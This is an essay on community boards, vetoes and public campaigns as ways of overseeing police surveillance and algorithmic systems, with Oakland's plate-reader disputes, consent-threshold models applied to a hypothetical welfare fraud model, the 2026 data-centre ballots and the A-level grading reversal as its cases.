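A licence plate reader photographs passing cars and stores each plate with the time and place. Oakland's police had 35 of them on patrol cars in 2021. In its own policy, the department promised audits and told officers to delete scans after six months. Hofer started asking for the records in 2019, and the police told him to file a public records request like anyone else, although he chaired an official commission.

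In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead ordered the police to hand over the documents. In August the police brought reports for 2019 and 2020 and admitted that nobody had done an audit for 2016, 2017 or 2018. The reports showed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the scans, and the police acknowledged that they were keeping the data for two years.

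Hofer sued the city that September as an individual and as head of the non-profit Secure Justice, because the commission was not a party. The city settled in early 2024, and the police agreed to follow state law and their own rules, according to The Oaklandside's *Oakland police hit with lawsuit for sharing license plate camera data*. Hofer alleges that the police broke the new rules from the day the rules took effect, according to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025).

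Joe DeVries, the city's chief privacy officer, who wrote the 2015 staff report, didn't think anyone was deliberately obstructing the commission. He blamed "missteps and misunderstandings" about which documents it needed and when. He may be right, but commissioners can't do their job without the documents either way. Commissioner Reem Suleiman said none of them had time to track down facts themselves. Two commissioners privately asked Hofer whether they should resign in protest.

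The commission had no lawyer or investigator, and its only dedicated support was DeVries, who had other duties. Seattle had a privacy staff of 18, three of whom worked full-time on its surveillance ordinance. Hofer came to believe that boards like his can't work at all without an inspector general, someone with staff who can demand records on residents' behalf. That would help, but the council committee also made a simpler mistake when it ordered the police to produce the documents without setting a penalty for failing to do so. If the council had suspended the readers until the documents arrived, the delay would have hurt the police more than the volunteers.

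### Four to two against, seven to one in favour

By 2024 plate readers were no longer only on patrol cars. The California Highway Patrol, a state agency that Oakland's commission has no power over, hired Flock Safety to install 480 fixed cameras in Oakland and along nearby highways. Oakland's police got access to the data under a three-year agreement, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). In autumn 2025 the police asked for a two-year contract between the city and Flock. It would cost $2.25 million, keep about 290 plate readers running, add 40 live video cameras and let the police connect to private cameras.

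| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Privacy Advisory Commission | 4–2 against |
| 18 November 2025 | Council's public safety committee | 2–2, so the proposal stalled |
| 11 December 2025 | Council's rules committee | Sent the proposal to the full council anyway |
| 16 December 2025 | Full council | 7–1 in favour |

The commission mainly worried that federal agencies could use the data to find immigrants. Hofer and another commissioner, Sean Everhart, resigned in November. The Mercury News' *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company* reports that they resigned in the week before the committee's tied vote and that the council had seemed ready to ignore the commission's advice. On 17 November Hofer sued again, alleging that at least six federal agencies had been able to search Oakland's data.

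After one committee tied on the proposal, the rules committee revived it. An activist told KQED that the public had less than 24 hours' notice before it did so (*Oakland's License Plate Camera Contract Is Back Up for a Vote*).

The council had reasons for overriding the commission. Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza told members that plate data had led to 98 arrests and the recovery of 32 vehicles and 29 guns since July 2024, and that homicides and carjackings were falling. The police had 509 officers, while a study the council had released recommended 877. Janani Ramachandran, a council member who had been sceptical of Flock, said "we really need this", according to a Bay City News report in Piedmont Exedra. The council also added safeguards against sharing data outside California and provided for five independent audits over the two years.

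The council heard 145 speakers. The people affected disagreed with one another, so the council did not ignore them by choosing a side. Tuan Ngo, an immigrant from Vietnam, wanted the cameras to protect immigrants' businesses from robbery. Alberto Parra said residents shouldn't be afraid to drive to work, church or school. An elected council is better placed than nine volunteers to choose between these views.

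The council's evidence was weak, though. Ninety-eight arrests in about 17 months is fewer than six a month, and some of those suspects would presumably have been caught without the cameras. Homicides were also falling in many other American cities. More importantly, the arrests don't show who else could search the data, which was the commission's question. Urquiza said the police had kept out agencies from other states since they began using the cameras. Hofer's lawsuit cited access logs recording millions of outside searches, but many of these may have been lawful searches by other Californian police. An auditor with the full logs could settle much of this, so it would have made sense to do the first audit before the vote.

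The city still hadn't signed the contract by August 2026. A local writer who follows the council reports in *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026) that the police confirmed this, but that nobody seems to know why. One guess is that the city is waiting for the result of a lawsuit. The new video cameras therefore haven't gone up, but the existing plate readers are still running, probably under the Highway Patrol's agreement. They scanned plates about 638 million times in 2025, a figure residents know because the ordinance requires the police to report it.

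The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission recommended refusing the contract but got only some changes to it. In June 2026, the commission was still reviewing annual reports and a revised policy on plate readers (*Meeting Agenda*, 2026).

Nearby boards have had similar trouble. In January 2026, two members of Berkeley's police oversight board resigned over reversed misconduct findings and difficulty getting records, leaving four of its nine seats filled (The Berkeley Scanner, *Police oversight board members resign*, 2026). In November, Marin County's new oversight commission voted unanimously to recommend that the sheriff immediately stop using plate readers (Mace, *Flock cameras under scrutiny*, 2026).

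### The legibility trap

Cities often deploy a system almost unchanged after residents object to it. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) think this has a lot to do with how agencies write down what residents tell them. An agency's report may have a place for worries about data security but none for the view that the agency shouldn't use the system at all. Officials can then respond to the first objection and leave out the second. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap. The idea comes from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify what they govern in order to administer it.

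They studied 22 documents, eight on Allegheny County's child welfare model, seven on facial recognition in Detroit and seven on surveillance in Oakland. Both researchers coded every document in five ways:

- whether it quotes residents, paraphrases them, counts them or leaves them out
- what it calls their contribution, such as "feedback" or "opposition"
- how it justifies the decision, for example as "data-driven"
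- whether residents appear in the main argument or in an appendix
- what residents said elsewhere that the document omits

In its published answers to common questions, Allegheny County reports that it sought input through "six project-specific meetings", but not what anyone said at them. Another document lists the people consulted, who included county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the 22 documents records the participation of a family that the model scored. Other researchers talked to affected families, who objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered this objection. The county evaluated how accurate the model was and whether it widened the racial gap in investigations, so these evaluations gave families no way to record an objection to the whole idea.

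Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without consulting the public or the city council. The council voted to extend it in September 2020. The activist Tawana Petty told members that a mostly Black city was using a racially biased technology on its residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Council member James Tate, explaining his vote, said that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool. Pandey and Saxena interpret this as the council turning a charge of racial injustice into one preference to weigh against another.

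That criticism is a little unfair to Tate, since crime victims are also affected persons and a council has to weigh their interests. But Petty had made a factual claim too, that the technology was biased, and the victims' wishes had no bearing on whether that was true.

Detroit passed an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. It exempts "exigent circumstances", which the police define themselves. Petty predicted that they would use the exemption repeatedly, and described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning. Pandey and Saxena argue that asking people to speak and never answering them is a harm in itself, because it wears down their ability to take part in politics. This seems plausible, but one campaigner's exhaustion is not much evidence for it.

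### Consultation before a decision, or as a record of one

Pandey and Saxena's most useful contrast is between consultation as an output of an agency's work and consultation as a precondition for it. Allegheny's meetings were an output, since the county held them and described them in its documents, but no decision legally depended on them. In Oakland, the commission's review is a precondition because the council must consider its recommendation before approving a system.

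Whether consultation is an output or a precondition would matter most in Calder if the city consulted no one. If it were an output, the city would only have to leave it out of its annual report. If it were a precondition, Teresa could ask a court to stop the purchase until the city had consulted claimants. In either case, the city could buy the model the day after consulting them, even if they objected.

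Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland with partly escaping the trap because its law provided for refusal before any particular dispute arose, the reviewing body was independent of the police, and the agency bore the burden of proof and had to justify itself again every year. These are good features, but the council holds the power to refuse, and the commission can only recommend that it do so, as the Flock vote showed.

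The study has limits that affect its main claim. Pandey and Saxena chose three American cases because they differed from one another, so readers can't infer from them how common the trap is. Deciding what a document leaves out requires interpretation, and the two researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and didn't publish a measure of how often they had agreed. Their evidence on Detroit's 2020 vote is a radio station's news report, which can't show what the council's own records leave out because a journalist chose what went into it.

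Oakland is also a counterexample to the claim that official records leave out demands not to deploy a system. The commission formally asked the council to suspend plate readers in 2021 and to reject the Flock policy in 2025. Officials understood both requests and turned them down, so Oakland's commissioners needed more power, whereas better records might have helped the families in Allegheny.

### How Amsterdam answered a different question

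Amsterdam's Participation Council put on record its objection that Smart Check, the welfare model, was disproportionate. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the nearly 1,600 applications in the live pilot would have been fraudulent, and the model would have scored more than 1,500 honest people to find them.

Officials went ahead because they hoped a carefully tested model would treat applicants more fairly than caseworkers did. They worked seriously to reduce bias, but that work addressed only how fairly the model chose people, while the Participation Council had questioned whether the city should score them at all. If the pilot had found no bias, the city would probably have kept Smart Check, even though the council's objection would have been just as strong.

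This is close to what Pandey and Saxena describe, although it happened in the city's response, not in its records. When a board advises against a system, the deployer should have to respond to the board's reasons in writing before continuing. That rule might have prevented the problem here, because Amsterdam would have had to say what rate of fraud justified scoring everyone.

The city eventually ended Smart Check because of the bias in the pilot, not because so few applications were fraudulent.

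### Boards chosen by the body they oversee

Oakland's police don't choose the commissioners who review them, but some organisations appoint their own critics. The results are better than one might expect, within limits.

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, set up an ethics committee in 2019 together with the region's elected police and crime commissioner. The committee reviews the force's data projects and publishes its minutes, but it has no legal power. In 2020 it considered a model meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had found a coding error, and correcting it showed that the model was far less accurate than they had thought. The committee unanimously advised against continuing with the model in that form, and the police never used it in operations. The committee helped to stop the model, but the police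 had little reason to fight for a system that didn't work.

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018. A year later the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. He said he wanted to start a public discussion. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

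The resignations helped because they embarrassed a company that sells to public bodies. But members can resign only once, and resigning removes the people most willing to object. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing facial recognition on Axon's body cameras, so the company's 2019 promise had lasted about six years.

The resignations changed less in Oakland, where the council had already heard the commission's objections. The council approved the Flock contract about five weeks later. Two commission seats were already vacant in September, so the commission may have been down to five members by the time of the vote. Overriding the commission still required the council to hold a hearing and a recorded vote, whereas Smith only had to issue a press release.

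### Who speaks for the people affected?

Calder wants a panel of 12 to review its fraud model. It could let the mayor appoint the members, hold an election among claimants, draw names by lot or ask advocacy groups to send people.

Appointment makes it easy to find people with useful skills, but it also lets the mayor choose only people who have never relied on benefits. An independent selection panel doesn't solve this if politicians can reject its choices. In Oakland, such a panel chooses four of the seven members of the Police Commission, a separate body that oversees the police department, as Oakland North's *City Council accused of undermining police commission* (2025) explains. The panel twice voted unanimously to reappoint two members. The council refused, and later refused again while unanimously approving two of the mayor's nominees, according to Local News Matters. The council said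 the panel hadn't searched widely enough for other candidates. That may have been a fair criticism, but the council could make it about almost any choice it disliked.

Elections work for German works councils because employees share a workplace and often know the candidates. Calder's claimants are mostly strangers to one another. If only 500 of the 10,000 applicants voted and the majority took every seat, an organised group with 251 supporters could fill the whole panel.

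If Calder drew 12 names by lot from the year's applicants, neither the mayor nor the software company could choose the members. But a panel this small could miss whole groups. Single parents file a fifth of the applications, and the chance that none would be drawn is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Calder could avoid this by reserving two or three seats for them. It would also have to pay members and cover childcare, or the people with the least time would decline. The members would be new to the subject and would depend heavily on whoever briefed them.

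Advocacy groups already know the rules and can keep working on a problem after individual claimants have moved on. They also have their own interests, as the taxi trade did in the Spanish audit of ride-hailing apps.

| Method | What it does well | How a deployer could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Finds skilled people | Choose friendly ones |
| Election | Lets claimants remove a bad representative | Fund a friendly candidate |
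| Selection by lot | Keeps the deployer from choosing | Control the briefings |
| Advocacy groups | Provide experience and staff | Threaten the group's grant |

The right way to choose a board's members depends on what the board is for. Oakland's privacy professionals were well qualified to notice that the police kept data for two years instead of six months. But they had no special claim to decide how much privacy the city should give up to prevent a robbery, and neither Ngo nor Parra had chosen them to do it. An audit panel in Calder could include claimants drawn by lot, who would choose the questions, and an advocacy group that knew how to investigate them. If the panel could also block the model, taxpayers would have a good reason to demand seats on it.

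### Captured or just ignored?

The six routes to capture affect these boards to different degrees.

| Route | Oakland's commission | Axon's ethics board |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | The mayor and council, not the police | The company |
| Money | No lawyer or investigator of its own | Depended on the company |
| Control of information | The police failed to produce audits and records for years | The company decided what to share |
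| Control of the agenda | The ordinance brings new technology before it, but the council controls what follows | The company could announce a product the board had advised against |
| Personal dependence or reward | Unpaid, though some members work in the technology industry | Members could value the connection with the company |
| Exhaustion | Severe, with vacant seats and resignations | Less clear, since members left over a single decision |

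By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Oakland's commission shows little sign of capture. It recommended suspending one police system and rejecting the expansion of another, and its chair sued the city. Axon's board also acted independently, voting against the company that had appointed it. The people in charge then overruled both boards.

Community boards' lack of binding power may have protected them from company influence. Flock did not need to win over the nine volunteers on Oakland's commission when the city council could reverse their decision by seven votes to one. If the commission's vote had been binding, a $2.25 million contract would have depended on six people, and two changed votes would have turned a 4–2 defeat into a 4–2 win. A board with that much power would need the kind of protection that German law gives works councils, including a ban on rewards for members and a guaranteed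 budget for experts. Oakland's commission has had only volunteers and the right to sue.

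## When does a veto protect people, and when does it block useful systems?

If Oakland's commission could bind the city, somebody would have to decide how many of its members must agree before the police can buy a new system. A high requirement would keep out more harmful systems, but it would also allow two or three members to block a system that helps almost everyone else.

### How many people should have to agree?

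The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out a way to balance these risks in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* follows one person choosing a rule for a group's later decisions, some of which she expects to harm her. The expected harm falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and it reaches zero when everyone must, because she can then refuse anything that would hurt her. But reaching agreement also takes more time and effort as more people have to agree. Buchanan and Tullock also count the value of good bargains the group never strikes as a loss from requiring agreement, and that includes a useful system that somebody blocks. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the burden of reaching agreement, including those lost bargains.

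They drew curves and gave no figures, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Let q be the share of people who must agree, from 0 to 1. Suppose harmful decisions cost 100(1 − q)² and reaching agreement costs 40q². The total is then:

Total cost = 100(1 − q)² + 40q²

Making the rule slightly stricter is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents outweighs the haggling it adds. The two are equal when 200(1 − q) = 80q, which gives q = 200 ÷ 280, or about 0.71. Nine members of a 12-member claimants' panel in Calder would therefore have to approve a model.

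If the panel gets clear documents and a paid adviser, and the cost of agreement falls to 10q², the balance becomes 200(1 − q) = 20q. The best q then rises to about 0.91, or 11 of 12 members.

| Share who must agree | Cost of harm | Total if agreement costs 40q² | Total if agreement costs 10q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| 0.71 | 8.4 | 28.6 | 13.5 |
| 0.91 | 0.8 | 33.9 | 9.1 |
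| 1.00 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 |

If reaching agreement took almost no time or effort, everyone should have to consent, as another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, concludes. A stricter rule also makes sense when more is at stake. If the harm were 300(1 − q)² and the effort of reaching agreement were still 40q², the best q would be 0.88 instead of 0.71. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect people to want stricter rules for decisions that could take away their property or other rights.

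The alternative to the system matters too. Suppose relying on Calder's caseworkers, including their mistakes, means a loss of 35 for each person. If reaching agreement adds a loss of 40q², letting the city use models is an improvement only if the rule requires between 50% and 93% of people to agree. Under unanimity the total loss is 40, so people would be better off keeping the caseworkers.

### Stakes, minorities and hold-outs

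The formula treats everyone's losses as equal, but Teresa could lose her rent money, while a pensioner with one address and a steady income risks almost nothing. A rule of 0.71 also allows the group to overrule 29% of its members. Single parents file only 20% of Calder's applications, so the model could go ahead even if all of them objected.

Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that their reasoning works only if people choose the rule without knowing which side of later decisions they will be on. They concede that it has little relevance to a society divided into fixed groups, one of which already dominates. Calder falls between these two cases. Some of its taxpayers will lose their jobs and apply for assistance, but a wealthy homeowner can be fairly sure that he will never apply, and would choose a lax rule.

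The smooth curve also hides the problem of hold-outs. If a model would save Calder $600,000 a year and all 12 panel members must approve it, each of them can demand most of that money in return for approval. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, describes a remedy from zoning in some American cities, where owners of nearby property could stop a change of use if 20% of them objected. Getting 80% of owners to agree is much easier than getting 100%, because a stubborn owner knows that the neighbours may settle and leave him with nothing. Requiring slightly less than unanimity therefore removes much of the reason to hold out.

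### When subjects want opposite things

People subject to an AI system often want different things from it, but anyone who proposes giving them a veto has to assume that they want roughly the same thing. A tax authority's fraud model, for example, scores both honest taxpayers and evaders. Suppose 8% of taxpayers evade tax. If 91% must approve the model, the evaders can block it with the help of just over 1% of taxpayers. If the threshold is 71%, they need the help of more than 21%. The authority can't exclude the evaders from the vote, because it needs the model to identify them.

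Child welfare is harder because people can disagree even when everyone is honest, and one score covers both a parent and a child. In Grimon and Mills's American trial, hospitals admitted fewer injured children from families whose scores caseworkers could see. Parents who feared an investigation might have vetoed that tool, and young children could not have voted against them. But those parents could also be protecting their children, because a needless investigation can harm a child too.

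New Zealand planned a model to predict risks to vulnerable children and dropped it after ethical objections. Pi and colleagues recount that the responsible minister said "not on my watch". Since the country never used the model, nobody can count the children it would have protected or the families it would have wrongly accused. People harmed by a system can point to what happened to them, but those who would have benefited from a blocked one usually don't know it.

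Patients can also have opposing interests. In 2023 New Zealand's health service faced a backlash over a score that set priorities for surgery partly by ethnicity, to reduce existing inequalities. On a waiting list, moving one patient from twelfth place to eighth pushes four others back. A review found the tool ethically justifiable, but the service abandoned it in 2024 and said clinical need should come first. A veto held by either the patients who moved up or those who moved back would have protected whichever list was already in use. A veto favours people who like the existing arrangement, and whether that is justified depends on how fair the arrangement is.

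Buchanan and Tullock thought that deeply divided groups face both problems at once. Their members fear one another too much to accept a lax rule, but they also disagree so much that a strict one would make decisions too hard to reach. The two economists thought such groups should decide fewer things together, but a hospital has to put its patients in some order. Rae (1975), a political scientist at Yale, went further and argued that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. The waiting list illustrates this, because every possible order puts somebody lower than they would agree to be.

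### Ways to limit a veto

Defenders of a veto can answer much of this criticism by narrowing the veto. They might require a supermajority, meaning more than a bare majority, but they have to specify whether it is needed to approve a model or to block one. If nine of Calder's 12 panel members must approve a model, four can block it, which suits a system that could do serious harm. If nine must vote to block the model, four supporters can save it, which suits a system that could not do such harm.

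A veto can also be limited to certain uses. Calder's panel might be able to stop the city from withholding a first payment because of a score, but not from using the score to choose which files to check afterwards. Teresa would get her rent money on time, and taxpayers would keep most of the benefit of the fraud check. This is probably the most useful of these limits, because it can block a system's harmful use while keeping the use that other people want.

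Time limits reduce the harm from a mistaken veto. The panel could block a model for a year while the city tested it on old applications without acting on the scores. If the test found no unfair disparity, the veto would lapse. If the panel also had to answer by a deadline, with no answer counting as consent, members could not use delay to win unrelated concessions.

The remaining safeguard is a neutral body that can overrule a refusal, as the conciliation committee can in Germany. This also limits how much a panel can gain by holding out. Suppose the city of Calder is certain to win, but the case would cost $40,000 and take two months, during which the city would lose $100,000 in savings. It then has no reason to concede more than $140,000. A neutral body can also hear from people the panel doesn't represent, such as children, through their own lawyer, in a dispute between parents and a welfare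 agency. The body must still judge whose interests should prevail, because no voting rule can settle that.

### Consent to projects on Indigenous land

The best-known attempt to give a group something like a veto is free, prior and informed consent. Consent must be given without pressure, before the project starts, and by people who know what the project involves. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in its 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Under the declaration, governments must consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent before approving projects that affect their lands. The rule is stricter for moving people off their land or storing hazardous materials there, both of which require consent.

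Lawyers and governments disagree about whether "in order to obtain" means a government must get consent or only try to. The declaration isn't a treaty, so it isn't binding on its own. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, wrote in 2009 that it gave no general veto, but that a serious impact on a people's lives or territory created a strong presumption against going ahead without their consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in a 2007 case from Suriname that the state needed consent for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory. Under both positions, as in Buchanan and Tullock's model, more agreement is needed where people have more to lose.

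Some national laws are stricter. The Philippines has required proof of consent for projects on ancestral land since 1997. Indigenous groups there have accused companies of getting that proof from leaders the community didn't recognise, which is capture through the choice of representatives.

The arrangement shows that a legal system can treat a group's consent as a real condition, but it is a weaker precedent for benefit claimants or borrowers. Indigenous peoples have their own institutions and territory, and they base their claim on a right to govern themselves that is often older than the state, while Calder's applicants share only a form and a waiting time.

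### The data-centre votes of November 2026

American voters recently used something much closer to a veto. On 3 November 2026 they decided 41 local measures in 10 states on data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI systems. That is CNBC's count, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Rogelberg's *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (2026) cites a consultancy's count of 45. By both counts the industry won only one.

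Some of these votes were only advisory and could not stop a data centre from being built. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They also rejected 13 measures that would have helped the industry. Several Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and one Wisconsin community will now vote on any development costing more than $450 million (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

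The voters were affected persons rather than subjects, because a data centre can bring its neighbours noise, strain on the water supply, jobs and tax revenue, but it doesn't score them or decide anything about them. They are easy to identify because they live nearby, which avoids one of the main difficulties with the all-affected principle. However, people elsewhere who would use the computers had no vote. Buchanan and Tullock would enlarge the deciding group for as long as the effects on outsiders outweigh the extra time and effort of reaching agreement. A town seems about the right size to decide about noise but too small to decide how much computing a country needs, since every town could reasonably refuse the building and still want the services that run in it.

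A veto that comes after a project has been approved can lead to a legal dispute, as it did in Trenton, Ohio. The city issued a zoning certificate for a 250-megawatt data centre in December 2025, and the developer, Prologis, says it has since spent more than $42 million. About 80% of voters then approved a 25-megawatt limit. Nine days later Prologis sued, arguing that the city can't apply the new limit to a project it has already permitted (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). If Prologis wins, the limit will block other large data centres but not the one residents were voting about. If it loses, it will have spent the money relying on a valid permit. A vote before the city issued the certificate would have avoided both outcomes. Claimants who got a veto only after Calder had bought its model would face the same kind of dispute.

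The industry's one victory, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, was over a measure closer to an audit than a veto. It would have required large projects to go through an independent review and a public hearing, with written findings based on evidence. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105. The mayor, who opposed the measure, disputes that the result was simply a vote on data centres, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The measure would not have affected the data centre already under construction there. The mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with that project's developer in July 2025, and the measure's main campaigner told Rogelberg that residents heard of the project only about three weeks before work began.

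Ballots protected the people of Trenton because most voters there expected to bear the costs. Calder's applicants make up 2.5% of their electorate, so a citywide vote on the fraud model would mostly reflect other voters' views of it.

### Forty-three contests over AI

Most people who object to an AI system can neither vote on it nor veto it, and Pi and colleagues studied what they do instead. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", which gave 296 results, and added cases from two academic studies and the news. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept the 43 in which identifiable people had made a concrete demand of an identifiable organisation, and excluded manifestos and general online discussion.

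One researcher coded all 43 cases for who objected, what they objected to, how the organisation replied and what happened. Two others each recoded half. They disagreed with the first researcher on 12 cases, mostly because that researcher had missed some sources, and the three settled those cases together after gathering more evidence. They grouped the organisations' replies into six kinds.

| Response | Example |
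|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas officials pointed to people whose home-care hours had risen, although nearly half of recipients had lost many hours |
| Restrict challenges | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it |
| Justify the algorithm | São Paulo's authorities defended facial recognition in the metro as a matter of public safety |
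| Avoid scrutiny | Idaho claimed that its formula for disability care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a French fine and kept up the practice in the meantime |

Pi and colleagues link the success of campaigns to five factors. Campaigns did better when the harm was concrete and traceable to one organisation, and when the people affected formed a visible coalition. Organisations gave way more readily when they had a cheap alternative. Campaigners also needed a court or regulator that could enforce a result, and they needed to frame the complaint so that it connected single incidents to a wider pattern.

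Having more of one factor doesn't make up for lacking another. In Idaho, people with disabilities sued over the budget formula in 2012. When the state claimed secrecy, they argued that it had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 it agreed to replace the formula. The state still hadn't finished by 2026, although a court had held it in contempt in 2025. The claimants had a clear injury, strong allies and a legal victory, but for years nobody made the state keep its promise.

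The study can't show how often such campaigns succeed. In its table, 16 of the 43 cases ended with the organisation abandoning a system or practice. But one of the academic sources was a study of abandoned algorithms, and the other cases came largely from news reports and lawsuits, so campaigns that failed quietly are probably missing. The researchers also knew how most of the disputes had ended when they looked for the factors behind success. The five factors are sensible suggestions, but someone still has to test them on cases chosen in advance.

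### How students stopped the A-level algorithm

One of the quickest successes among the 43 concerned A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. The government cancelled them in 2020 because of the pandemic, so teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm that relied heavily on the ranking and the school's past results. An outstanding student at a school that rarely produced top grades could miss out on a top grade because of how earlier students had done.

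The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had submitted, and state schools suffered disproportionately. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students protested in the streets and lawyers threatened to sue. Within days the government dropped the algorithm and restored the teachers' grades.

The students had no formal veto, but circumstances helped them. They all got their results on the same morning, they knew exactly who was responsible, and the government could use the teachers' grades it already had on file. Pi and colleagues found the same combination of immediate harm, clear responsibility and a ready alternative in three other cases that ended within the year, including Stanford's 2020 vaccine algorithm, which left most frontline doctors in training out of the first round.

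The government also avoided a conflict among the students. Anyone whom the algorithm had graded above the teacher's assessment kept the higher grade, so no student had a reason to defend the algorithm. As a result, universities had to find room for far more qualified applicants than they had expected. The protest isn't evidence that the teachers were more accurate. They had been generous overall, and more than a third of the final grades were A or A*, up from about a quarter the year before.

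People without a veto are most likely to stop a system when stopping it costs little. In São Paulo, the authorities argued that abandoning the metro's facial recognition would cost more than keeping it, and the dispute was still unresolved after more than four years. A formal veto would make the most difference in cases like this one, where protest isn't enough. But if the authorities are right about the cost, a mistaken veto would also do the most damage in these cases, so the neutral body is most important there.

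A veto also matters more to people who can't organise as the students did. Calder's applicants get their letters at different times of the year, and many would not want their neighbours to know they had applied. Teresa is unlikely to meet any of the other 799 people the model wrongly sent to the fraud team.
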